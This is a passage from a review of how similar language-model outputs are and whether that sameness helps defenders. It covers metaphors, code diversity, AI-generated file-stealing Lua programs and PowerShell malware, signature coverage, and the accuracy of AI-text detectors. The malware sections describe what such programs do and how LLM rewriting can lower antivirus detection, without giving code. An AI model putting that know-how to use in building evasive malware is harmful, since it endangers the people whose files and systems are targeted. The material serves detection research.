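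Next they tried to change the answers by changing the training examples. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples plus 30 that showed how to phrase a metaphor. None of the 30 concerned the five topics they planned to test, yet the model strongly favored one image for most of those topics. In further runs they added one metaphor for each tested topic. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favored, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share stayed between 1% and 12%. When it compared the topic to food, the model never learned the comparison. After training on an example that likened time to a sandwich, the model's most common answer was still a river, at 48%.

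Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. The models produced varied metaphors when completing a plain sentence, but each mostly repeated one metaphor when the sentence began the way a helpful chatbot would. With that opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%.

The evidence that pretraining causes the similarity is limited. The interventions covered one kind of writing, five topics and one small base model, and the researchers didn't examine the pretraining text. Their claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a new answer holds only for light exposure, since the model learned the unlikely time metaphor when the same example appeared five to seven times. Developers fine-tune commercial models on far larger sets of examples, which could contain many such repetitions.

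Parikh's tests of one-word answers give similar results, with exceptions. He followed the OLMo 3.1 32B model through its training and counted how often its answer matched the most common one among 105 models. The base model matched 23% of the time, rising to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% at the end of training. Part of that increase comes from the model learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also checked which of the popular answers each base model gave the highest probability. In 56% to 68% of categories, that was already the 105 models' most common answer, compared with 17% by chance.

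The pattern was different for "serendipity", the most common answer to "Pick a word". The base model never produced it in 199 attempts, but it was the top answer after supervised fine-tuning, at 14%, and later stages reduced it to 2%. So fine-tuning can bring out an answer that the base model almost never gives. Later training can also change how repetitive a model is. According to Parikh, two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share the same pretraining, yet the earlier version gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories and the later version in only seven. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* similarly finds that fine-tuning can increase or decrease a model's diversity.

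The evidence suggests that pretraining largely determines which answers a model ranks highly, and that later training determines how often it gives them. If so, an update could leave a model's top answers the same but substantially change how often they appear. A detection rule that caught 80% of one version's outputs might catch 40% of the next version's.

### Programs that solve the same problem

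Unlike a slogan, a program has to work, which limits how much it can vary. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) tested whether models use as many different algorithms as people do. For each of 1,000 problems from programming competitions, it compared the correct solutions that people had submitted, about 27 on average, with the correct solutions from 24 models, which each made 50 attempts. All the programs compared were in C++ and passed every test.

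Algorithms don't fall into neat categories, so Jangra and Muresan used the Vendi score, which works like the effective number but needs only a measure of similarity between items. For $n$ programs, the software builds an $n \times n$ table of their similarities, divides it by $n$, and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to one and take the place of the shares:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

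For two programs with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The score is 1 if the programs are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38.

The human solutions scored 14.27 for variety, and those of the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. That is 34% of the human score, but the paper reports 31%. Its detailed results suggest that the difference comes from the number of solutions compared. A larger set of programs tends to score higher, and the model had about 43 correct solutions per problem, more than people did. When Jangra and Muresan compared sets of equal size, the model scored 4.18 and people scored 13.29, which gives 31%.

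The percentage of the human score that a model reaches isn't a good way to rank models. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reached 85% on its matched sets, but it solved so few problems that each set held only about eight programs, and people's solutions to those problems also varied little.

Diversity prompting, which means asking a model for varied answers, narrowed the gap in diversity between models and people. With the best strategy, Gemma 4 31B reached 70.5% of human diversity on the 412 problems for which both it and people had at least 25 correct solutions. Over all the problems it could solve, its diversity score was 8.83, compared with 13.31 for people. Pooling solutions from all 24 models without diversity prompting gave only 6.69. Using diversity prompting with three models and pooling the results raised the score to 9.53, at three times the cost. These results don't show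 how the added variety affects detection.

Pooling helped little partly because different models tended to choose the same algorithms. Jangra and Muresan also picked two human solutions with different approaches for each problem, and found that the more popular an approach was among people, the more often models used it (a correlation of 0.695). A detection rule built on a model's usual algorithm would therefore also match the most common human one.

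The Vendi score is only as reliable as the similarity measure behind it. Jangra and Muresan trained theirs on language models' judgments, and it agreed only modestly with the majority verdict of six language models (AUROC 0.727). A score of 14.27 therefore doesn't mean that people used 14 algorithms.

### Programs that look alike

Two programs can use the same algorithm but be written differently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares the written form of programs by 12 models that attempted 224 problems in five programming languages. It uses CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in short sequences of code with similarity in grammatical structure and in how data moves through the program.

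In C++, similarity averaged 0.76 between programs from the same model and 0.55 between programs from different models, with similar gaps in the other languages. The gap was widest in short sequences of code, which suggests that each model reuses its own templates. These sequences are also the closest thing in the study to material for a detection signature. Similarity within a single model ranged from 0.67 for Qwen2.5 to 0.88 for Gemma 3. Prompt style mattered much less. Programs from the same style of prompt scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than programs from different styles, even though one style asked for unconventional solutions.

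This does not necessarily conflict with the large effect of diversity prompting in Jangra and Muresan's tests. They measured algorithms rather than written form, and their best strategy showed the model its earlier solutions, which a general request for something unconventional does not do.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that, on ordinary test inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The overlap was larger when the same model had written both programs. This is consistent with the "error signature" that Wang and colleagues proposed for finding insecure code.

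Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, directly compared AI-written code with human code. They collected 787,562 functions (self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had three models write each one again from its description. The models' versions were about half as long and varied less in length. In Python, for example, human functions averaged 12.8 lines and the models' averaged 6.6.

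Improta and colleagues compared style by training a simple statistical model on each author's code and measuring how well it predicted the other authors' code. They treated all the human programmers as one author. In all three languages, the AI models' code grouped together, separate from the human code.

Much of the difference in predictability between human and model code came from the names given to variables and functions. ChatGPT's Python code was even slightly harder to predict than the human code, because its names were so varied. When Improta and colleagues replaced all names and values with generic labels, human code became the least predictable in every language. The structure of the models' code was therefore more repetitive even where its names were not, which makes a signature that looks for a particular name less useful.

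The grouping compared four collections of code, one for each "author", with more than 200,000 functions per language in each. Two collections can differ clearly on average while many individual functions could belong to either, so the result doesn't show that anyone could classify a single function. The length difference may also come partly from the task, because a model that sees only a short description doesn't know about the special cases the original programmer had to handle. The models were older, including GPT-3.5 for Python and Java.

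The code that people publish is also changing. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, examined more than 22,000 code repositories linked to research papers. Language models tend to name things in snake case, with words joined by underscores, as in *max_length*. The share of Python function names in this style rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Programmers may be adopting the models' habits, or models may have written more of the code. Xu and colleagues also note that some of the trends began before language models were common. Whatever the cause, a rule that separates AI-written code from the human code of 2020 will separate it less well from the code that people publish now.

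### From similarity to signatures

A signature needs a string that appears in many of the items a defender wants to catch and in few harmless ones. None of these studies directly measured how often outputs share such strings, and average similarity is a poor substitute. Suppose twenty programs share an odd 40-character comment but nothing else. Their average similarity would be low, yet one signature would catch them all. Another twenty might use the same algorithm, with its steps in the same order, but different names and comments. A tool that compares algorithms would rate them as very similar, but they might share no string longer than a routine command that millions of other programs also contain.

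Highly similar ideas are more useful for clustering than for methods that need exact matches. Defenders often see only the finished program, and even similar source code may not produce similar programs. Payer and colleagues' modified compiler could turn the same source code into programs with few usable strings in common.

Repeated wording, such as the shared iPhone phrase and the code templates that each model reused, comes closest to providing a signature. But a filter that searched for the iPhone phrase would also block ads from honest shops that had used a chatbot to help write them.

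## Do malicious programs written repeatedly by one model share a detectable pattern?

Studies of harmless text and code show that a model's outputs resemble one another on average, but not whether they share strings that a signature could use. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) examined this for malicious code in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, using 200 working versions of one program generated by Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. The versions varied a great deal in structure, yet a few search patterns covered them all. Much of that overlap probably comes from the design of the experiment rather than from the model.

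### Two hundred versions of one program

The program steals files. One part finds files of a chosen type, a second encrypts them, a third sends them to a server, and the main script runs these three parts in order. Hortea and colleagues ran everything in an isolated environment with decoy files and a stand-in server on the same machine. The programs are in Lua, a small scripting language that runs directly from source text, so a scanner would examine the text the model wrote.

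Half of the programs came from requests that described only the job. The other half came from requests that also asked for something unlike the earlier versions. Automated tests checked every part, and only programs that passed counted, because broken programs would have inflated the differences.

The researchers deleted comments and blank lines before measuring, so a telltale comment like the odd one in the photo-renaming scripts had no effect on the distances.

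### Distance between trees and distance between embeddings

The first measure compares structure. Software that processes code first turns it into a tree showing which operations contain which others. The line "total = price + tax" becomes a tree with five nodes: the assignment, the name "total", the addition, and the names "price" and "tax". The line "total = price + tax + tip" has two more nodes, a second addition and the name "tip", for seven in all. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of nodes one must add, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. Here it is two. Hortea and colleagues divided this number by the size of the larger tree, which gives 2/7, or 0.29. Identical trees score 0, and the maximum is 1.

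The second measure uses UniXcoder, an embedding model built for code. The distance between two programs is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Hortea and colleagues call this semantic distance and treat it as a measure of what the code does. But all the versions passed the same tests, so a pure measure of function would put them at distance zero. The average distances ranged from 0.025 to 0.171, which suggests that the embeddings also reflect how the code is written.

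Other studies support this doubt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, tested several embedding models, including UniXcoder, and found that they struggled to tell whether two pieces of code did the same thing. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, compared 14 embedding models for code and found that those that preserved more information about style and structure tended to be worse at grouping programs by function. "Embedding distance" is therefore a safer name than "semantic distance".

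### How much the versions differed

The table shows the average distance between pairs of versions in each group of 100.

| Part of the program | Structural, plain requests | Structural, requests for variety | Embedding, plain requests | Embedding, requests for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.347 | 0.376 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting files | 0.379 | 0.432 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Sending files | 0.241 | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.099 |
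| Main script | 0.085 | 0.384 | 0.025 | 0.144 |

Three of the four parts varied considerably in structure even with plain requests. The main script, which only had to connect the other parts, hardly varied. Requests for variety added little to the average structural distance of the other three parts but more than quadrupled the main script's. They also removed near-duplicates. The two most similar encryption parts produced by these requests were still 0.26 apart.

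The programs repeated some choices that these averages don't show. In the plain group, 89 of the 100 encryption parts used the same type of cipher, and all 100 sending parts used the same network protocol and data encoding. Asking for variety changed some of these choices but didn't make them diverse. For example, 92 of the sending parts used the same new encoding, which may be why their embedding distance fell.

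Unlike Jangra and Muresan, who had human solutions to their programming puzzles, Hortea and colleagues had no human-written versions for comparison. We therefore can't tell from an average structural distance of 0.35 whether the model's programs varied more or less than those of 100 programmers would have.

### Programs that fit no cluster

The researchers next tested whether clustering software would group the versions together. They used DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. According to the survey *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (S, Li and colleagues, 2026), DBSCAN starts from items with enough neighbors within a chosen radius, adds those neighbors to the cluster, and continues outward until it can add no more. It labels the remaining items "noise".

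When the requests asked for variety, DBSCAN labeled 93% of the file-finding parts, 88% of the encryption parts and 90% of the main scripts as noise, meaning they belonged to no cluster. An analyst who relied on this method would miss almost all of the family. Hortea and colleagues attribute the scatter to the requests for variety. That explanation fits the main scripts, none of which were noise under plain requests, but it fits the file-finding parts less well, because 91% of them were already noise.

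These percentages depend heavily on the radius, as the sending part shows. Its versions fell outside every cluster, and so counted as noise, 81% of the time with plain requests but only 2% of the time with requests for variety, although the average structural distances were nearly equal. For each group, the researchers used the radius with the best silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and well separated. That radius was 0.05 for the plain versions and 0.35 for the others. At 0.35, most of the plain versions would probably have joined a cluster too.

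The silhouette score is also a questionable way to choose the radius for this method. *Internal Evaluation of Density-Based Clusterings with Noise* (2025) explains that the score assumes clusters gathered around a center, while density-based clusters can have any shape. For the plain file-finding parts, the best-scoring radius placed only nine of 100 versions in clusters. The high noise figures therefore show that the versions formed few dense groups at the chosen radius, not that a defender using another radius or method would fail.

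Malware from real attacks can also be hard to cluster. S and colleagues describe a study of 12,993 files, mostly from malware for internet-connected devices, in which a similar method left up to 68% of the data unclustered. They warn analysts not to dismiss the unclustered files, which may be unknown variants or new families.

### Few patterns, many programs

Hortea and colleagues looked for signatures by splitting each program into tokens, here meaning the words and symbols of the code, and listing every run of one to ten tokens. They discarded runs made up entirely of Lua's own keywords, operators and library names. They then looked for a small set of the remaining runs such that every version contained at least one. They first picked the run that appeared in the most versions, then the run that appeared in the most versions not yet covered, and so on.

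A single run of tokens covered all 100 versions of the sending part and all 100 of the main script, for both kinds of request and for every run length from one to ten tokens. No part needed more than three runs. The encryption parts from plain requests needed three at a length of ten tokens. When the requests asked for variety, the file-finding and encryption parts needed two each.

Nine in ten of the main scripts written for variety belonged to no structural cluster, yet one pattern appeared in all the scripts. The Ghost virus had millions of possible arrangements, but all of them also shared a pattern.

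### Where the shared patterns came from

Hortea and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the connections between a program's parts fixed and varies only the code inside each part. But their requests had already fixed those connections. So that the parts would work together, the requests specified each part's function names and inputs, and how the main script should read its settings. A version that changed these things would usually have failed the tests and been left out of the sample.

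Patterns caused by the request can easily look like the model's habits. Hortea and colleagues report that all 100 main scripts from plain requests pause for exactly 0.2 seconds between transmissions, and list this as one sign that the model had settled on a single template. But their requests required that pause, to keep the stand-in server stable.

The shared patterns are weak evidence of mode collapse, because the specification allowed only one way to connect the program's parts. Human programmers given the same specification would have used the same names.

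Choices that the requests left open are better evidence of the model's own habits. One example is the common type of cipher in the plain versions, although the researchers did not test whether it would provide a usable signature. Some habits were less stable. In the plain group, 23 of the file-finding parts limited how many levels of subfolders they searched, a precaution that the request had not mentioned, but such precautions disappeared when the requests asked for variety.

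Shared connections could still help a defender. If an attacker reuses one specification for many versions, a name recovered from one version may identify the others. The name would link the programs to a specification, and perhaps to a campaign, but not to a model, because another attacker using the same model with a different specification could produce different names. The protocol keywords in a worm's messages were less likely to change, because the victim's software required them.

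### Rules that met no new samples and no harmless code

Hortea and colleagues picked each rule after seeing all 100 versions it had to cover. They call the coverage of the best single rule a "detection ceiling", which is accurate because it is the best possible result on programs they already had. A more demanding test would derive the rules from some versions and try them on others.

The sample size gives some reassurance, but not much. If an analyst chose a pattern in advance and then found it in all 100 randomly drawn programs, they could be 95% confident that it appears in at least 97% of programs from the same source, meaning only the same model given the same kind of request. Here the researchers chose the patterns afterward, and the versions written for variety weren't independent draws because each request took earlier versions into account.

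Sets of two or three rules need particular caution because the last rule may exist only to catch a few samples the others missed, and what those samples have in common may be a coincidence. Polygraph, a system that built signatures for worms, similarly included coincidental similarities in its signatures when it had only two samples to learn from.

The paper reports no test of any rule on harmless code. Discarding runs that contain only Lua's own vocabulary removes patterns that would match almost any Lua program, but many of the remaining patterns would still match some harmless programs. A single token was enough to cover every version of two parts, and a one-word rule can easily match harmless software. For instance, the name the researchers specified for the sending function refers to synchronizing data, which ordinary backup programs also do.

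Tools that generate signatures for practical use normally check whether a pattern also appears in harmless files. *AutoPYara* (Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes rules for YARA, a widely used system for matching malware. The tool looks for byte sequences that are frequent within a malware family and excludes those common in harmless files. A rule can also require several sequences to appear together.

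Ninan and colleagues used about 71,000 malicious and 22,000 harmless Windows files that an antivirus company had collected from customers in the United States, Brazil and Japan over eight years. Their best configuration covered up to 14 percentage points more of the malware than an earlier tool, mainly because they changed how the software divided each malware family into smaller groups. A real family can be so varied that one pattern won't cover it, unlike 100 programs built to a single specification.

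Hortea and colleagues also did not run commercial antivirus products on their programs. *LLMalMorph* (2025) and other studies have found that antivirus products detect malware less often after a language model has rewritten it.

### Does a single embedding cluster hurt defenders?

When the model was asked for variety, the embeddings of three of the four parts formed a single cluster. Hortea and colleagues consider this bad for defenders because a tool that relies on embeddings could not tell the variants apart.

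Similarity between versions helps a defender recognize a new version of known malware, although an analyst tracing how a program changed from one version to the next needs to tell them apart. *AsmRAG* (2026) proposes a detector that retrieves code that does similar things, on the reasoning that rewriting a program can change its bytes and instructions a great deal without changing its underlying logic. By this standard, the embedding model did well on the encryption parts, because it grouped together all the versions written for variety even though the researchers found a different cipher design in each.

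Similarity among malicious programs helps detection only if harmless programs are less similar to them, and Hortea and colleagues didn't embed any harmless programs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) explains that the embeddings of code models can crowd into a narrow region, so that even unrelated programs have high cosine similarity. The encryption parts written for variety had an average cosine similarity of 0.892. If an ordinary encryption tool in Lua scored about the same against them, their similarity would be of little use for identifying malware. Schaeffer and colleagues raised a similar objection to the Artificial Hivemind results, which also lacked a matched baseline.

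The count of one cluster also depends on the search settings, because it means that no radius the researchers tried split the versions into two or more groups. The smallest radius was 0.05. Main scripts from plain requests also formed a single cluster, but the average embedding distance between them was half that radius, so the search would have missed any finer groups among them.

The data suggest that embeddings could link variants of this program to one another. But nobody has measured whether they could also separate the variants from legitimate software, so the single cluster could help or hurt defenders.

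### Different text, similar behavior

Hortea and colleagues examined only the text of the programs. Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, also compared what programs did when they ran. They collected 1,944 malicious scripts and one-line commands in PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows, and paired each with a written description. They trained four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on most of them. The models then wrote new scripts from the descriptions of items held back for testing.

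Pianese and colleagues ran each new script and its real counterpart in a sandbox and recorded which of 198 behavioral detection rules each one triggered. The rules came from a public collection that security researchers maintain. To compare two scripts, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of rules both scripts triggered divided by the number that at least one triggered.

The comparison covered the 212 test cases in which the real script triggered at least one rule. For the best model, the median score was 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the real ones. A rule that recognizes the behavior of existing malware would therefore often recognize the AI-written version too, even though the text of the two scripts often differed.

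The specification may also explain part of this result, because the descriptions set out the malware's actions step by step. Each test paired one new script with one real script, so the tests don't show how much a model's scripts vary when it repeats the same task. The study does not report how often harmless administrative scripts trigger the same rules. Still, a script's behavior is tied more closely to the task than its names are.

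Pianese and colleagues also checked the scripts for poor style with a standard Microsoft tool. Before the researchers compressed the models to run on less powerful hardware, 41.9% to 44.0% of the scripts had no warnings, depending on the model, compared with 38.9% of real malware. The AI-written scripts were slightly neater, but a gap this small would be almost useless for telling them apart from real malware.

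### Small models and false diversity

Hortea and colleagues also tested seven small open models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, that can run without a commercial provider. They made 19,771 attempts, all on the file-finding part. The five smallest models produced no working programs, the second largest succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts, and the largest succeeded in 5.1% (126 of 2,480).

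Those 126 programs appeared more varied than Claude's. Their average structural distance was 0.452 and their average embedding distance 0.416, compared with 0.347 and 0.065 for Claude's plain versions of the same part. When the researchers read the programs, they found that the difference came from broken code. Some programs had ordinary prose in the middle, unfinished blocks or calls to functions that don't exist.

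This explanation is hard to reconcile with the count of 126 working programs. Either faulty code passed the tests or the comparison included failed attempts. Either way, the distance measures could not distinguish inventive code from damaged code. Davey and colleagues had a similar problem when the smallest models wrote gibberish in languages other than English, which made those models' answers look varied.

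Small models can overcome this low yield. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, found that the largest of these models could reliably produce working programs when the task was stated differently. The somewhat larger models that Pianese and colleagues trained on malware also worked. Defenders cannot collect samples from such a model if an attacker has trained it privately.

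## What do detectors of AI-written text measure, and how well do they work?

A few patterns covered all 200 of Hortea and colleagues' programs, but those programs came from one model and one specification. Detectors of AI-written text aim to recognize the output of many models on any subject. The two kinds are statistical detectors, which calculate how predictable a text is to a language model, and trained classifiers, which learn from examples labeled as human or AI. A predictable text need not resemble other AI outputs, so a detector's success is evidence of homogeneity only if the detector relies on that resemblance.

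### Observed and expected surprisal

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.61. Models tend to choose likely words more consistently than people do, so AI-written text usually has a lower average surprisal.

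Average surprisal alone is misleading when a text's subject is odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Its average surprisal under Falcon, an open model, was 2.20, well above the typical values for both human and AI text. The value was high because Falcon was given the passage without the request that led to it. A detector that used only average surprisal would have classified the passage as human.

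Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by comparing the observed surprisal with the surprisal one would expect at the same points in the text. It uses two closely related models, A and B. Apart from a minus sign, *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) gives the score, following the official code, as:

$$\text{score} = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_B(x_i)}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sum_v p_A(v)\,\log p_B(v)}$$

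Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $v$ runs over every token that could have appeared there. Both models calculate probabilities from the preceding text. The top line is the average surprisal of the actual text under model B. The bottom line is the average surprisal under model B if model A had chosen each token.

Suppose a writer can use a common, less common or rare word at each of four points in a text. Model A gives these words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and model B gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Their surprisals under model B are 0.693, 1.204 and 1.609, so the expected surprisal is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.938. A text with three common words and one less common word has an average surprisal of 0.821 and a score of 0.821/0.938, or 0.88. Replacing one common word with the rare one raises the score to 1.12. Hans and colleagues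 treat scores below 0.901 as AI-written, so Binoculars would flag the first text but not the second. The capybara passage scored 0.73 because its expected surprisal was also high, at about 3.0.

A long text sampled from model A's own probabilities would score about 1, because its surprisal would be close to the expected value. Hans and colleagues report that human text also averages around 1. A text therefore falls below the threshold only if it uses likely words more often than model A's probabilities imply. Model A is a base model, so Binoculars probably depends partly on the loss of diversity that later training often causes in the models people use.

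Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the observed surprisal from the expected surprisal, instead of taking a ratio, and divides the result by the standard deviation that random word choices would produce. The two four-word texts would score 0.73 and −0.70, with higher scores indicating AI. *SPADE* (2026) describes the underlying idea as AI-written text being at a local maximum of probability, where most alternative wordings would have been less probable.

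### Variation within a text

Two texts can have the same average surprisal but differ in how much it varies from word to word. Four words with surprisals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average as four with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6.5, but their variances are 0 and 9. Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that human writing is more like the second case, with occasional surprising words among predictable ones. They compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo on similar topics. Both average surprisal and variance ranged more widely across the human essays, while the AI essays clustered at lower values.

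The DivEye detector calculates nine statistics for each text and trains a small classifier on them. Four describe the distribution of surprisal: its mean, its variance, how lopsided it is and how often extreme values occur. Two describe the change in surprisal from each word to the next, and three describe how that change varies. The average change between neighboring words probably contributes little, because everything in between cancels out and leaves only the first and last words.

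Basani and Chen report that DivEye outperforms earlier statistical detectors by up to 33.2% and improves other detectors by up to 18.7% when combined with them. Typical gains are smaller, but the results suggest that variation contains information that the average misses.

### Learning from labeled examples

Developers train a classifier on many labeled examples of AI and human text until its scores separate the two groups. This doesn't require a theory of how the groups differ.

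Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built classifiers of this kind. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce each abstract to its key points and write a new one from those points. For each detector, they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 3,164 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each. Each pair covered the same research, so the classifier could not separate the groups by topic. They also converted curved quotation marks, dashes and similar typography to plain forms, because publishing and indexing had already stripped these from the human abstracts and a classifier could have learned that difference instead of one in the writing.

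The commercial detector Pangram follows a related approach on a larger scale. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that its developers train it on human texts and on AI texts made to match them closely. They also use negative mining, in which they find examples the classifier gets wrong and train it on more like them. The same paper describes GPTZero, another commercial detector, as a neural network trained on human and AI text, whereas Epoch AI, a research organization, says GPTZero relies on surprisal and its variation within a text. GPTZero may have changed, or it may combine both methods.

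### Predictable text and similar text

A text's predictability depends on the probability a language model assigns to its words, not on how closely it resembles other texts. A weather forecast and a cake recipe can both be predictable word by word yet share almost no phrases. A hundred phishing emails could all contain the same invented company name, even though a language model would assign that name a very low probability.

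Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT measure predictability. They score each text without comparing it with other outputs, so they can flag human-written text. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous texts, and three fell on the AI side of the threshold. The US Constitution had the lowest score, 0.76, because language models have largely memorized it. DivEye also measures predictability, but its small classifier learns what the surprisal patterns of AI texts have in common.

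A trained classifier can recognize a new text only if it shares something with the training examples, but the shared part may be small. If every AI essay contained one of a thousand words that people never use, a classifier could learn the list and catch every essay, even if most pairs of essays had no listed word in common. High accuracy therefore shows that AI outputs differ from human writing in some consistent way, not that they are nearly the same as one another.

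Researchers can learn more about homogeneity by testing detectors on models the detectors were not trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector for each of their 23 model versions and tested each on all 23, setting every detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. The detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3. The one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, also an OpenAI model. Models from the same period resembled one another more than a company's older and newer models did.

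For each pair of versions, the researchers compared how often the rewrites used each word, on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. The more the vocabularies differed, the less well detection carried over (a rank correlation of −0.85 across 253 pairs). Word choice may not be the cause, but a detector that used only word frequencies failed at the same points. At least for scientific abstracts, then, the similarity between models that helps defenders is real but limited to models from the same period.

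Similarity between models may also explain why Binoculars works on models it was not designed for. Hans and colleagues speculate that modern models are alike because they have nearly identical components and are trained on much the same web text.

### How accurate are they on ordinary text?

The standard benchmark of 2024 was RAID, which included AI text from the models of the time and human text from 11 domains, including research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news. The RAID paper compared detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 5%, partly because their scores were not comparable. *Who Writes What* (2025) showed this again. With a cutoff of 0.5 for both detectors, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 23.2% of RAID's human texts and Binoculars flagged none.

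The models that generated RAID's text are now old. Later evaluations have added newer models, commercial products and tighter limits on false positives, such as ARB's 1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 of RAID's human texts and on text from newer models, and neither made an error. But a detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would make no errors on 200 human texts about 37% of the time.

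The best commercial detectors also rarely flagged human writing in larger evaluations. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages written before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews. Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used essays of 250 to 500 words that applicants to a master's program submitted from 2020 to 2022, when they could have made little use of ChatGPT. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 of the old PNAS abstracts. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector labeled as AI-written.

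| Evaluation | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, blogs, fiction and science | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Isley and colleagues, admissions essays | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, abstracts | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |

The figures from Jabarian and Imas use a cutoff of 0.5. Those from Isley and colleagues count only "AI" verdicts, and for GPTZero only high-confidence ones. Of Originality.ai's 19 errors in Epoch AI's test, 16 were on fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai leaned toward calling text AI-written. The paper ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second.

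The detectors also caught most AI text that came from simple requests. In Epoch AI's test, which used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pangram missed none of 297 passages, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. Jabarian and Imas tested four models from 2025. At a cutoff of 0.5, the share of passages missed ranged across models from 1.3% to 2.7% for Pangram, 0.3% to 2.9% for GPTZero and 2.7% to 37.3% for Originality.ai. They report even lower error rates for Pangram, but for those they chose a separate cutoff for each genre using the same passages they tested on, which a company screening its email couldn't do.

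Open detectors do much worse as a group, and estimates of their accuracy vary widely. A RoBERTa classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrongly flagged 6.6% of human texts on RAID, while the same kind of classifier wrongly flagged 95% in Jabarian and Imas's test. Both results used a cutoff of 0.5. Differences in genre alone seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the two studies may have processed the scores differently.

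Nearly all these tests used a model's ordinary settings. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) points out that high reported accuracy usually depends on those settings.

### New models and unfamiliar domains

Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text while flagging only 0.01% of human text. On Nakajima and Mizuno's scientific abstracts, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two open classifiers each missed more than two-thirds of every model version's rewrites, even at a false positive rate of 1%. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the detectors gave AI abstracts higher scores than human ones only modestly more often than chance. Detection was probably harder here because scientific abstracts follow strict conventions and the rewrites kept the content of the human originals.

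Detectors work much better when they have trained on output from the model they need to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites when they had trained on the same model version. But new models appear before anyone has trained a detector on their output. When the classifiers had trained only on a company's earlier versions, they still caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. The vocabulary of these two versions also differed most from that of their predecessors.

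Running a detector for every version at once increases false alarms. Each of the 23 detectors flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%, compared with about 21% if their errors had been independent. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The 23 detectors did better when recalibrated as one system, but they still missed about one in six of that model's rewrites.

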